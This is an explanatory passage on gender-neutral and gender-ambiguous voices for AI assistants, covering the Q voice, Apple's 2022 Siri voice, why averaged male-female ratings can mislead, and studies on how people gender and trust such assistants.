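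The best-known gender-neutral voice is Q, which a group including Copenhagen Pride and the creative agency Virtue presented in 2019. The group recorded human speakers, altered a voice to lie between about 145 and 175 hertz, and then had thousands of people rate it on a scale from male to female. Apple used a simpler method for an American Siri voice it added in 2022, recording a member of the LGBTQ+ community. Apple doesn't describe that voice as neutral, and many users presumably hear it as a man or a woman.

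A voice can get an average rating of 3 on a scale from 1 (male) to 5 (female) even if no listener hears it as gender-neutral. The average is 3 if 100 people all rate the voice 3, but also if 50 rate it 1 because they are certain they hear a man and 50 rate it 5 because they are certain they hear a woman. Tests of gender-neutral voices need to report how the ratings were spread and let listeners answer "neither" or "I can't tell".

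The researcher Selina Jeanne Sutton argued in *Gender Ambiguous, not Genderless* (2020) that gender-ambiguous voices leave gender open rather than remove it, so listeners may assign one themselves. People also assign gender when there is no voice. Bazazi and colleagues cite research by Wong and Kim in which people tended to see ChatGPT as male, but could see it as female when the researchers emphasised abilities such as emotional support. An ambiguous voice could therefore sound male when it explains a tax form and female when it comforts someone.

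Making an assistant's gender ambiguous seems to have little downside. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no significant loss of trust, and *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* concluded that an ambiguous voice could reduce biased reactions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, people cooperated more with AI partners labelled non-binary or without a gender than with those labelled male, but less than with those labelled female.

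A voice can also be useful even if individual listeners don't hear it as neutral. If half of its users hear a man and half hear a woman, the company is no longer presenting every user with a woman who takes orders.
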